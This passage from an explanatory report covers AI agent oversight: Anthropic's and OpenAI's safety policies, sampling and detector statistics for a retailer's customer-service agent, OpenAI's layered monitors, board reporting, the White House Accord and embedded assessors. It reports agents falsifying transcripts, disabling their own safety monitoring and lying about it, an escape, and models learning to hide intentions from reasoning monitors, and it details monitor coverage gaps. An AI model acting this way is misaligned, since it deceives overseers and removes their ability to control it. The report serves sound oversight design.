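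By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It also asked for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These additions cover how a model behaves as well as what it can do. The board's role is less definite, because an internal advisory group "may" review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them. A firm direction would specify which decisions must go to the committee.

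### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The trigger was a capability threshold, and the response was to stop until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic could revise the policy, but until it did, the commitment applied whatever its competitors were doing.

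Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

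- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. It will delay until its own are at least as good.

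Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

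Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

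The ambiguity is a weak reason for dropping the commitment. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which suggests that a company can act on ambiguous evidence. The argument about competitors is stronger. A retailer that suspends its agent protects its own customers whatever other shops do, but an AI developer that pauses may not make the world safer if a careless rival takes its place. The effect of a pause depends on how close the rivals are and whether any of them would pause too, and Anthropic does not estimate either.

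Critics reply that a commitment is most valuable when keeping it is costly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. These decisions are evidence of good faith, but outsiders cannot infer from them what Anthropic will do next time.

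Zvi also objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own pursuit of more powerful AI induces others to race. If so, the company helps create the competition it cites as its reason for not pausing alone. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a position between the two sides. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A board faces the same choice on a smaller scale if it sets a suspension trigger that it would be unwilling to see used.

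In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of dated goals that it grades in public but does not treat as binding. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its paid programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, after a comparison with results from outsiders between April and September. A goal with a date and a test is easier to check than a promise to be careful, but Anthropic did the grading itself, and GovAI notes that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting.

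Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, when version 3.4 took effect, but none of the revisions restored the earlier commitment. In April it added that it might consider pausing in situations its two promises don't cover. It later let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on changes to the policy, request outside reviews of risk reports.

Two of them changed the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to make as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report on the company's stock market filing, adds that Anthropic has not always noticed such acceleration immediately, expects it may soon reach the threshold,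 and is considering another update to the policy.

Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in late November the company nevertheless held back new models and delayed training by six weeks. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time, but until then Anthropic can end them without breaking a commitment.

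## Monitoring through logs, samples, alarms and human review

Under the retailer's direction, managers must investigate when wrong refunds exceed 1% of cases, and staff must suspend the agent after one confirmed disclosure of customer data. To apply these rules, somebody has to count the wrong refunds and recognise a disclosure among about 1,667 cases a day, far more than a few people can read. The retailer can keep complete records, have people read a random sample, and use software to check every case for the faults the retailer fears most.

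### What to record

If a customer complains that the agent e-mailed her new address to her former husband, a reviewer has to find out what the agent sent, where it got the address and why it sent it.

| Record | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including the customer's messages and any notes the agent wrote for itself | Whether somebody asked for the action, or the agent misread an unclear request |
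| Tool calls, with the data sent and returned | What the agent did, which may differ from what it told the customer |
| Approvals, with what the person saw and how long they took | Whether a person agreed to this action, and on what information |
| Outcomes, such as payments, complaints and reversals | Whether the action did harm, and how much |
| Model version and settings | Whether the behaviour began when the supplier or staff changed something |
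| Agent identity, and the person or agent it acted for | Which agent acted, and on whose authority |

Here the tool calls might show that the agent followed the access rule and opened only the record linked to the case, but the couple still shared an account. If three similar complaints had arrived since a model update on Tuesday, the version record would also give the reviewer reason to suspect the update.

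OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026, so the retailer should take the record of tool calls from its own order and payment systems. It can also compare each day's refunds in the agent's log with the money that left the retailer's bank account. Each agent needs its own login, or nobody can tell which of two agents changed an order. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, though they say the maturity of the supporting evidence varies considerably.

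A complete log also puts every customer's data in one place. The retailer should restrict who can read it, and the agent should have no access to it.

### AGENTSAFE and the recording of plans

In *AGENTSAFE*, three IBM employees, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), propose that logs also record an agent's goals, plans, confidence and reasons for each tool call, along with the results. Software would compare these records with approved rules while the agent works. In their example, a hospital agent may open only the records of patients assigned to the clinician who asked. If an agent that should be summarising one patient's record starts querying the whole database, a check for drift halts it and flags the case for review.

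They would also sign log entries cryptographically to make later tampering detectable, and record every human decision to approve, modify or deny a high-impact action. A company could then count how often its reviewers overrule the agent.

AGENTSAFE is a proposal, which Khan and colleagues explain through imagined agents in hospitals and financial trading. They do not list a trial on a working agent among their contributions, so a company that adopted it would have to measure for itself how many faults the checks catch and how much legitimate work they interrupt. Signatures can show that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but an agent's stated reason for an action may be wrong from the start.

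### Random samples and control limits

Behaviour A, the wrong refunds, is common enough for a sample to reveal a change. Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen cases a week, or about 2.6% of the total. If each clerk checks 800 cases a month, this takes about 1.6 clerks. At the normal rate of 0.5%, the reviewers will find an average of 1.5 wrong refunds a week, but by chance none in some weeks and three or four in others.

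A control limit, an idea from factory quality control, is a threshold that ordinary luck rarely crosses. If a share *p* of all cases contains a wrong refund, the chance of finding exactly *k* of them in a sample of *n* is

**C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*. With *n* = 300 and *p* = 0.5%, the chances of finding six or more add up to 0.43%. An alarm at six would therefore be false about once in 230 weeks, or a little over four years.

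If the rate of behaviour A jumps to 2%, reviewers find six wrong refunds in an average week. The alarm has a 56% chance of sounding each week, so it takes about two weeks on average. By then the extra loss is around $40,000, which leaves about three days before it passes the board's $50,000 tolerance. In about one in 11 such episodes, the alarm still hasn't sounded after three weeks, when the loss reaches $63,000.

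The alarm takes much longer to detect a smaller rise. The table compares other limits and a sample drawn only from cases that ended in a refund.

| Weekly sample | Alarm at | False alarms | Average wait if A rises to 1% | Average wait if A rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases of any kind | 4 wrong refunds | Every 15 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 300 cases of any kind | 5 | Once a year | 5 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
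| 300 cases of any kind | 6 | Once in 4 years | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 300 cases with a refund | 12 | Once in 4 years | 3–4 weeks | 1 week |

At 1%, the extra loss is $1,000 a day, so a 12-week wait costs $84,000. Sampling only refunds cuts this to about $25,000 for the same amount of work, because reviewers no longer spend 70% of their time on cases that cannot contain a wrong refund. The retailer should still have people read some cases of every kind, because reviewers who read only refunds would never see the agent wrongly refusing refunds or doing something nobody thought to look for.

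The board's trigger, a rate above 1% over seven days, means four or more wrong refunds in 300 cases. It would go off falsely about three times a year, which is tolerable for an investigation but too often for a suspension. False alarms also add up across measures. If the retailer tracked 20 unrelated measures, each with a limit as strict as six in 300, it would still get a false alarm about every 11 weeks.

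Sampling is a poor way to detect behaviour B. Suppose a change raises the rate of disclosures to 0.1% of cases, or 50 a month. A weekly sample of 300 cases would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of including at least one. On average, it would take nearly four weeks for a reviewer to see one, and about 45 disclosures would have occurred by then. If the rate were one in 20,000 cases, the average wait would be more than a year.

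Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic only through a 0.2% sample, and that the incidents in its cyber evaluations occurred in that traffic. Even if an incident had left signs in 100 separate transcripts, the sample would have had only an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

### Detectors for rare behaviour

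A targeted detector is software that checks every case for one known behaviour. For behaviour B, it might compare the names, addresses and order numbers in each outgoing message with the customer's own record. It would make mistakes, for example when a customer has sent a gift to a friend and asks where it is.

Suppose the detector catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. In a month with 50 disclosures and about 50,000 harmless cases, it catches 45 disclosures and raises about 500 false alerts. Only about one in 12 of the 545 alerts is real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes staff about 91 hours, more than half of one person's working month.

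With 1.5 real alerts a day, staff would probably confirm a disclosure within a day or so and suspend the agent, as the direction requires, so it would not run for the whole month. The lasting burden is checking 500 false alerts, which takes staff 83 hours a month even if the agent has disclosed nothing. If the agent discloses data once in 20,000 cases, only about one alert in 220 is real.

For rare behaviour, reducing false alarms is therefore often more useful than catching a few more real cases. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would find four or five more of the 50 disclosures. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce alerts from 545 to 95 and review time to 16 hours, making it more likely that staff examine each alert properly.

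A second automated check can do much of this work. If it passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, staff need 11 hours to review about 65 alerts, 40 of them real. The two checks together catch 81% of disclosures instead of 90%. That reduction may be acceptable at 50 disclosures a month, but in a normal month, when almost every alert is false, the retailer could have people review more of them.

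### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's monitoring system works the same way on a much larger scale, with checks that use few resources on most activity and more resource-intensive checks on the rest. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* sets out the layers the company described on October 29, 2026.

| Layer | What it examines | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to a reviewer model, with a random 5% of the rest |
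| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
| Investigating agent | Records from the agent's whole task, and code run in isolation to check evidence | Cases go to the next layer or, for less sensitive work, straight to a person |
| Automated investigation | The transcript, compared with network logs and earlier incidents | An alert, if the evidence supports one |
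| Human responders | The evidence and the affected systems | Containment |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. For training runs of its most advanced models and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and uses the reviewer model directly. In these cases, the reviewer model checks the activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

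The random 5% is meant to catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour that the probes may miss. At the retailer, a similar sample would work well for finding a common fault that the detector had missed altogether, but it would rarely catch behaviour B. If the detector missed five disclosures a month, a 5% sample of the unflagged cases would contain one of them about every four months.

By the end of October, according to The Tribune, the system covered all of OpenAI's internal use of Codex. It also covered every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models that match or exceed GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI said it monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

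The human layer has narrower coverage. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where OpenAI has turned on paging, which calls a responder to act. OpenAI has found that false alarms prevent it from paging people around the clock for everything, so it does this only for frontier training. It pages people during office hours for other work and does not page anyone for internal Codex use.

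This matters because agents also run at night and on weekends. If an alert came at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours would pass, and the retailer's agent would handle about 4,400 more cases in that time. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday, during an evaluation.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI adopted in August, under which responders should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false. The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it relies on somebody reading the alert. Some critical alerts now pause the work automatically, and in October OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would do the same for any critical alert not dismissed in time. Once someone decides to intervene, *Control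 Room*, OpenAI's central system for stopping research work, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI's main published results are the replay of the July incident and the escape that its monitors caught in September. It has also reported that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other models, Terra and Luna, though it had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. It has not published detection rates, so outsiders cannot repeat the retailer's calculation for OpenAI's system or tell how many escapes the system would miss for each one it catches.

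The independent evidence on OpenAI's monitoring system concerns an older version. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, and that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. A monitor's catch rate applies only to the traffic it reviews, so a monitor that reviews 90% of traffic and catches 90% of the faults there catches 81% overall.

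### Reviewers who approve everything

After 200 false alerts, a reviewer may expect the next one to be false and close it after a glance. A clerk who approves refunds above $200 may likewise come to trust an agent that is usually right. Khan and colleagues link this tendency, called automation bias, to vague definitions of human overseers' responsibilities.

Reviewer error can do large harm even if reviewers miss only half of the problem cases they see. A jump in behaviour A to 2% would then look like a rise to 1%. With the alarm set at six in 300 cases, the average wait for an alarm would grow from two weeks to 12, and the extra loss from about $40,000 to about $250,000.

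The retailer can look for signs of this in its own records. Reviewers should find no wrong refunds in about 22% of normal weeks, so four such weeks in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 400. The agent may have improved, but it is more likely that the reviewers have stopped looking. Similarly, if one refund in 60 is wrong, a clerk who approves 200 in a row had only about a 3% chance of being sent no wrong ones. A fall in review times from ten minutes to one would be another warning.

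A more direct test is to plant known faults among the real cases. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted disclosures, managers can estimate that reviewers miss about 40% of real ones, though 20 is too few for a precise figure. The planted cases have to look real, because people can learn to recognise tests, as models can. If results are poor, managers need to send reviewers fewer alerts or rotate the work, because telling tired reviewers to concentrate will probably not help for long.

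### Drift, small steps and silence

An alarm compares current results with a baseline, so it can miss a gradual rise if managers keep updating the baseline. If they reset the normal rate of wrong refunds each month to match the month before, and the true rate rises from 0.5% by a tenth each month, no single month looks unusual. After a year, however, the rate is nearly 1.6%, and the retailer has lost about $346,000 more than it would have at 0.5%. The alarm should therefore compare results with the rate the board accepted when it approved the agent, and only the board should be able to change that rate.

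A fixed baseline can mislead because customers and their requests change. The retailer gets more returns in January than in June, and a higher error rate may reflect harder cases. OpenAI faces the same problem when it compares models in real use, and reduces it by running different models on a fixed set of past conversations. The retailer could run the same few hundred old cases each month. If the agent's results on these stay the same while the live error rate rises, a change in customers or their requests is a more likely cause than a change in the agent.

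Harm may also result from several steps that each look acceptable. An agent might confirm a customer's street in one conversation, the house number in another and the postcode in a third. Each reply could pass a detector that examines one case at a time, although together they disclose an address. The retailer therefore needs to group records in other ways too, such as by the customer whose data the agent used or by the bank account that received the refunds. These wider groups will include more coincidences, such as large families with many orders, and so produce more false alerts.

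A monitor that sends no alerts may have stopped working. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports two cases from October 2026, both during internal coding work. A staff member had told one agent not to send messages about its task, and it took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent removed monitoring from a program it was moving, then told the user that it had not.

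The retailer can guard against this by treating a day without alerts as a warning. Its detector normally raises about 16 false alerts a day, so a day with none almost certainly means something has stopped working. Staff could also send a harmless test case through the detector every hour and check that an alert arrives. The agent should not have permission to change the detector, the log or the list of people who receive alerts.

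### Monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can recognise bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI's reviewer models depend partly on this written reasoning, so they become less useful if it stops reflecting what the monitored model is doing.

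OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising models for bad intentions in their reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and taught them to hide their intentions. OpenAI now leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour, and keeps the example in the training data, so that models don't learn to hide misbehaviour from the monitor. OpenAI accepts the risk that training may go on encouraging misbehaviour that earned a reward.

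AI agents may still become harder to monitor. OpenAI says its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says monitoring reasoning may become less effective as models do more computation without writing it out.

The retailer can limit its exposure by basing its detectors on the agent's actions. A check that compares an outgoing address with the customer's record works equally well whatever the agent wrote beforehand. The agent's written reasoning is most useful for finding out why something happened, or for catching a plan before the agent carries it out.

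A drop in alerts is also harder to interpret when an agent becomes harder to monitor. If alerts halve after a model update, the new model may behave better, or the detector may miss more of its errors. Reviewers can find out which by checking a random sample for wrong refunds and disclosures without using the detector's results. The same check is useful after staff rewrite the agent's instructions to reduce alerts, since the rewrite may have changed only the wording that triggered the alerts.

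### What to require from a supplier

Most companies that use agents did not build the underlying model. The retailer can record everything the agent does through its own systems, but it may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none. It also cannot see changes the supplier makes to the model, or faults that other customers have reported.

Suppliers' own monitoring fills only part of this gap. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring system for some outside use of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the feature is available, the software can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Customers therefore have to provide the human review themselves, and a retailer that turned on the alerts without assigning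 anyone to read them would gain little.

Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model, because OpenAI monitors requests through only some of its programming interfaces. If OpenAI has agreed to store none of a customer's data, the monitor may also have less context. The retailer has to weigh the risk of letting the supplier hold its customers' conversations against the risk of missing a fault that shows only across several of them.

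A contract can deal with much of this:

| What the retailer cannot see | What to require |
|---|---|
| Changes to the model or its safeguards | Advance notice, a version number with every response, and time to retest before the old version disappears |
| Which activity the supplier monitors | A written list of the products, connections and uses covered, with notice of changes |
| How well that monitoring works | Catch rates and false-alarm rates, with a description of the tests |
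| Faults found at other customers | Notice within a fixed number of hours if the same fault could affect the retailer |
| The supplier's records of an incident | Retention for an agreed period, and access for an investigation |

The notice period should start when anyone at the supplier learns of the fault. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the US government about its agents' access to a Medicare portal, and a supplier that has promised only "prompt" notice could take as long.

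Even a small retailer with no power to negotiate with a large AI company can choose a supplier that offers fixed model versions, and route every payment, e-mail and record request through systems it controls. It could also run the same 200 test cases each night to detect unannounced changes. Answers vary a little from night to night, so it would first need a few weeks of results to establish the normal range. If the agent usually approves 58 to 62 refunds in those cases but approves 75 one night, staff can ask the supplier what changed and send refunds to clerks until they have an answer.

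## Reports to the board and independent checks

Managers have to turn the records into a few figures that directors can compare with what the board decided. By the end of a quarter, the retailer's detector has raised more than a thousand alerts, and the board committee may have half an hour for all of them. A thousand alerts could be a good result or a bad one, so directors need a statement they can judge, for example that the agent almost sent three customers' data to strangers, that the tolerance is zero, and that the repair is 40 days late.

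### A one-page board paper

The table shows such a paper, filled in for a quarter in which customers shared wording that got them refunds. Wrong refunds (behaviour A) rose from 0.5% of cases to 2% in the second month, and staff took eight days to find and correct the fault.

| | Behaviour A: wrong refunds | Behaviour B: disclosing customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Result against tolerance | Worst episode cost an extra $24,000; tolerance $50,000 | No confirmed disclosures; tolerance none |
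| Trend | 0.5%, 0.9% and 0.5% of cases in the three months | Three messages halted, against one last quarter |
| Detection delay | Seven days | Staff checked two halted messages within an hour and one after nine hours |
| Share of activity monitored | People checked 9% of refunds | Detector read the replies in full in 80% of cases |
| Overdue corrections | None | Separating shared accounts, 40 days late |
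| Near misses | Loss came within $1,000 of the trigger that sends every refund to a clerk | The three halted messages contained another customer's address |
| Not observed | Most refunds that the agent wrongly refused | Attachments, such as invoices and return labels |

The $24,000 is an estimate from a sample. If reviewers found 20 wrong refunds among the 300 they checked that week, the true loss could be between about $12,000 and $41,000. The paper should give that range, because a director may be comfortable with $24,000 but not with $41,000.

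It is easy to overstate how much agent activity is monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring in July 2026. About 10% of the traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may also have gone unreviewed. If both figures apply to the same traffic, the monitors reviewed between 68% and 85% of it. A board that asked only whether the company monitored its agents would not have learned of these gaps.

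The paper should end with the decision managers want. Here they might ask to keep the agent running while they separate the shared accounts. The committee could agree, or send every case on a shared account to a clerk until that work is done.

### How a green rating can hide behaviour B

Busy managers may prefer to report one number. The agent paid about 950 wrong refunds in the quarter and handled the other 99.4% of cases correctly, which earns a green rating against a target of 99%. If it had also disclosed the data of 20 customers, the figure would still round to 99.4%.

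The average hides bad episodes of behaviour A too. If the fault had lasted 17 days, the extra loss would have been $51,000, over the board's tolerance, but wrong refunds would still have averaged only 0.78% of cases over the quarter.

Even a separate green rating for behaviour B could mislead, because "no confirmed disclosures" would be true even if some had gone undetected. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the disclosures in the messages it reads, and staff correctly confirm 90% of those. The detector reads the replies in full in only 80% of cases, so the retailer stops about 65% of disclosures (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the three halted messages were 65% of the total, one or two more probably reached the wrong person. Three is too few for a precise estimate, and invoices and labels contain more addresses than ordinary replies do, so the real number could be higher.

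The overall rating should be the same as the worst line's rating, so that good results on refunds cannot offset bad ones on privacy. Managers should mark a line grey if they leave a substantial part of the activity it covers unmeasured. Behaviour B would then be grey at best until the detector can read attachments.

### Getting information from outside management

The paper also depends on a decision that the directors may not notice. The board's direction requires staff to suspend the agent after the first confirmed disclosure. Managers decided that a halted message did not count as a disclosure, so the agent kept running. Their reading is reasonable, since nobody received the data, but the same managers would have had to find 63 clerks to replace the agent if it had been suspended.

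Managers choose what to count, define the terms and write the report by which the board judges them. Most managers will be honest, but even an honest manager can lack information. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board in early July 2026, although their own responders did. Directors need several other ways to learn what is happening.

A committee of a few directors has time to read more than the one-page paper. At the retailer, it could review one incident each quarter, from the first alert to the final repair. Tracing the message that waited nine hours might show that nobody was on call that Sunday, which the directors could not learn from an average response time.

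An expert director is more likely to ask how many disclosures the detector misses. OpenAI's board gained one in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. A director with these views is unlikely to approve a board paper without scrutiny. The other directors may leave the subject to the expert, so the paper should use terms they can all follow.

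Internal audit can check the paper. The auditors should not run the agent or report to anyone who does, and the committee should have a say in appointing and removing the head of internal audit. To test the 80% figure, the auditors could compare the case numbers in the detector's log with those in the order system, then recheck a sample of alerts that staff dismissed. A retailer too small for an audit department could pay an outside firm for a few days' work.

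The committee should also meet the auditors and some of the on-call staff without managers present. Staff need a safe way to approach directors. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows anonymous reports and prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Whether staff use such a policy depends on what they have seen happen to colleagues who raised concerns.

### The White House Accord

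On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The two-page text sets out a similar system of checks, with four layers, for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

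| Layer | What the company should have | Equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Checks on models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems | The refund limits, the access rule and the detector |
| Internal checking team | People who confirm that the controls and detection work and that the company fixes problems | Internal audit |
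| Outside auditor or evaluator | An independent assessment of whether the controls work | A firm that the board committee appoints |
| Independent board committee | Directors who oversee the work, hear from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | The committee that reads the one-page paper |

The fourth layer addresses the board's dependence on managers by having both sets of auditors report to the committee. If the committee heard only from the teams running the controls, it would get only those teams' view of their own work.

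The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law later. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". That could happen if a company chose what its auditor saw and then advertised the result.

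OpenAI moved towards the third layer on November 16, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the Accord. The assessors' terms differ greatly, which suggests that the Accord leaves a lot for each company to decide.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already had a committee of the kind the Accord describes. It announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with a 90-day review of the company's safety practices as its first task. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major model releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and safeguards and advises the company's leaders.

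The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. This makes it more independent of commercial pressure but may put it further from the daily work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising less oversight than its agreements with state attorneys general were meant to ensure, and suggests it may lack the staff and access to do more. The coalition concedes that much of the relevant information is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is weak or just does not publicize its work.

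The new assessments may give the committee better information. One assessor, Transluce, will send it a complete, unredacted report and may take disputes directly to the committee.

### The four embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a company for a period, with access to systems and records that outside testers do not normally see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations. The table draws on the organisations' own announcements and on OpenAI's post as quoted at length in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

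| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and time | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
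| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests and monitors missed | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its activity and monitoring | Not specified |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, on released models only |

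Apollo Research has the broadest of the four tasks. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the task into four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it has occurred while OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The third question requires evidence from real use, so the assessment does not depend only on artificial tests.

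METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but they haven't settled its scope. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Zvi compares it to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

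Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no fee, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides the equipment. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's requests to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee.

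Apollo's terms on publication, as Zvi quotes them, are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions.

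The most serious restriction may be the ban on publishing Transluce's results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a fault in a model like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, the committee would learn of it but the public would not, and would have to rely on the committee to act.

These terms still improve on earlier ones, because a reader of the new reports should at least be able to see where the gaps are. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. During a review of OpenAI's monitors in July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked under escort on equipment that never left the building. CNA reports that the two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

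### The complaint of narrow access

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers argue that the agreements fall well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

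Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the lawsuit, but the terms the article cites come from announcements by the assessors and OpenAI.

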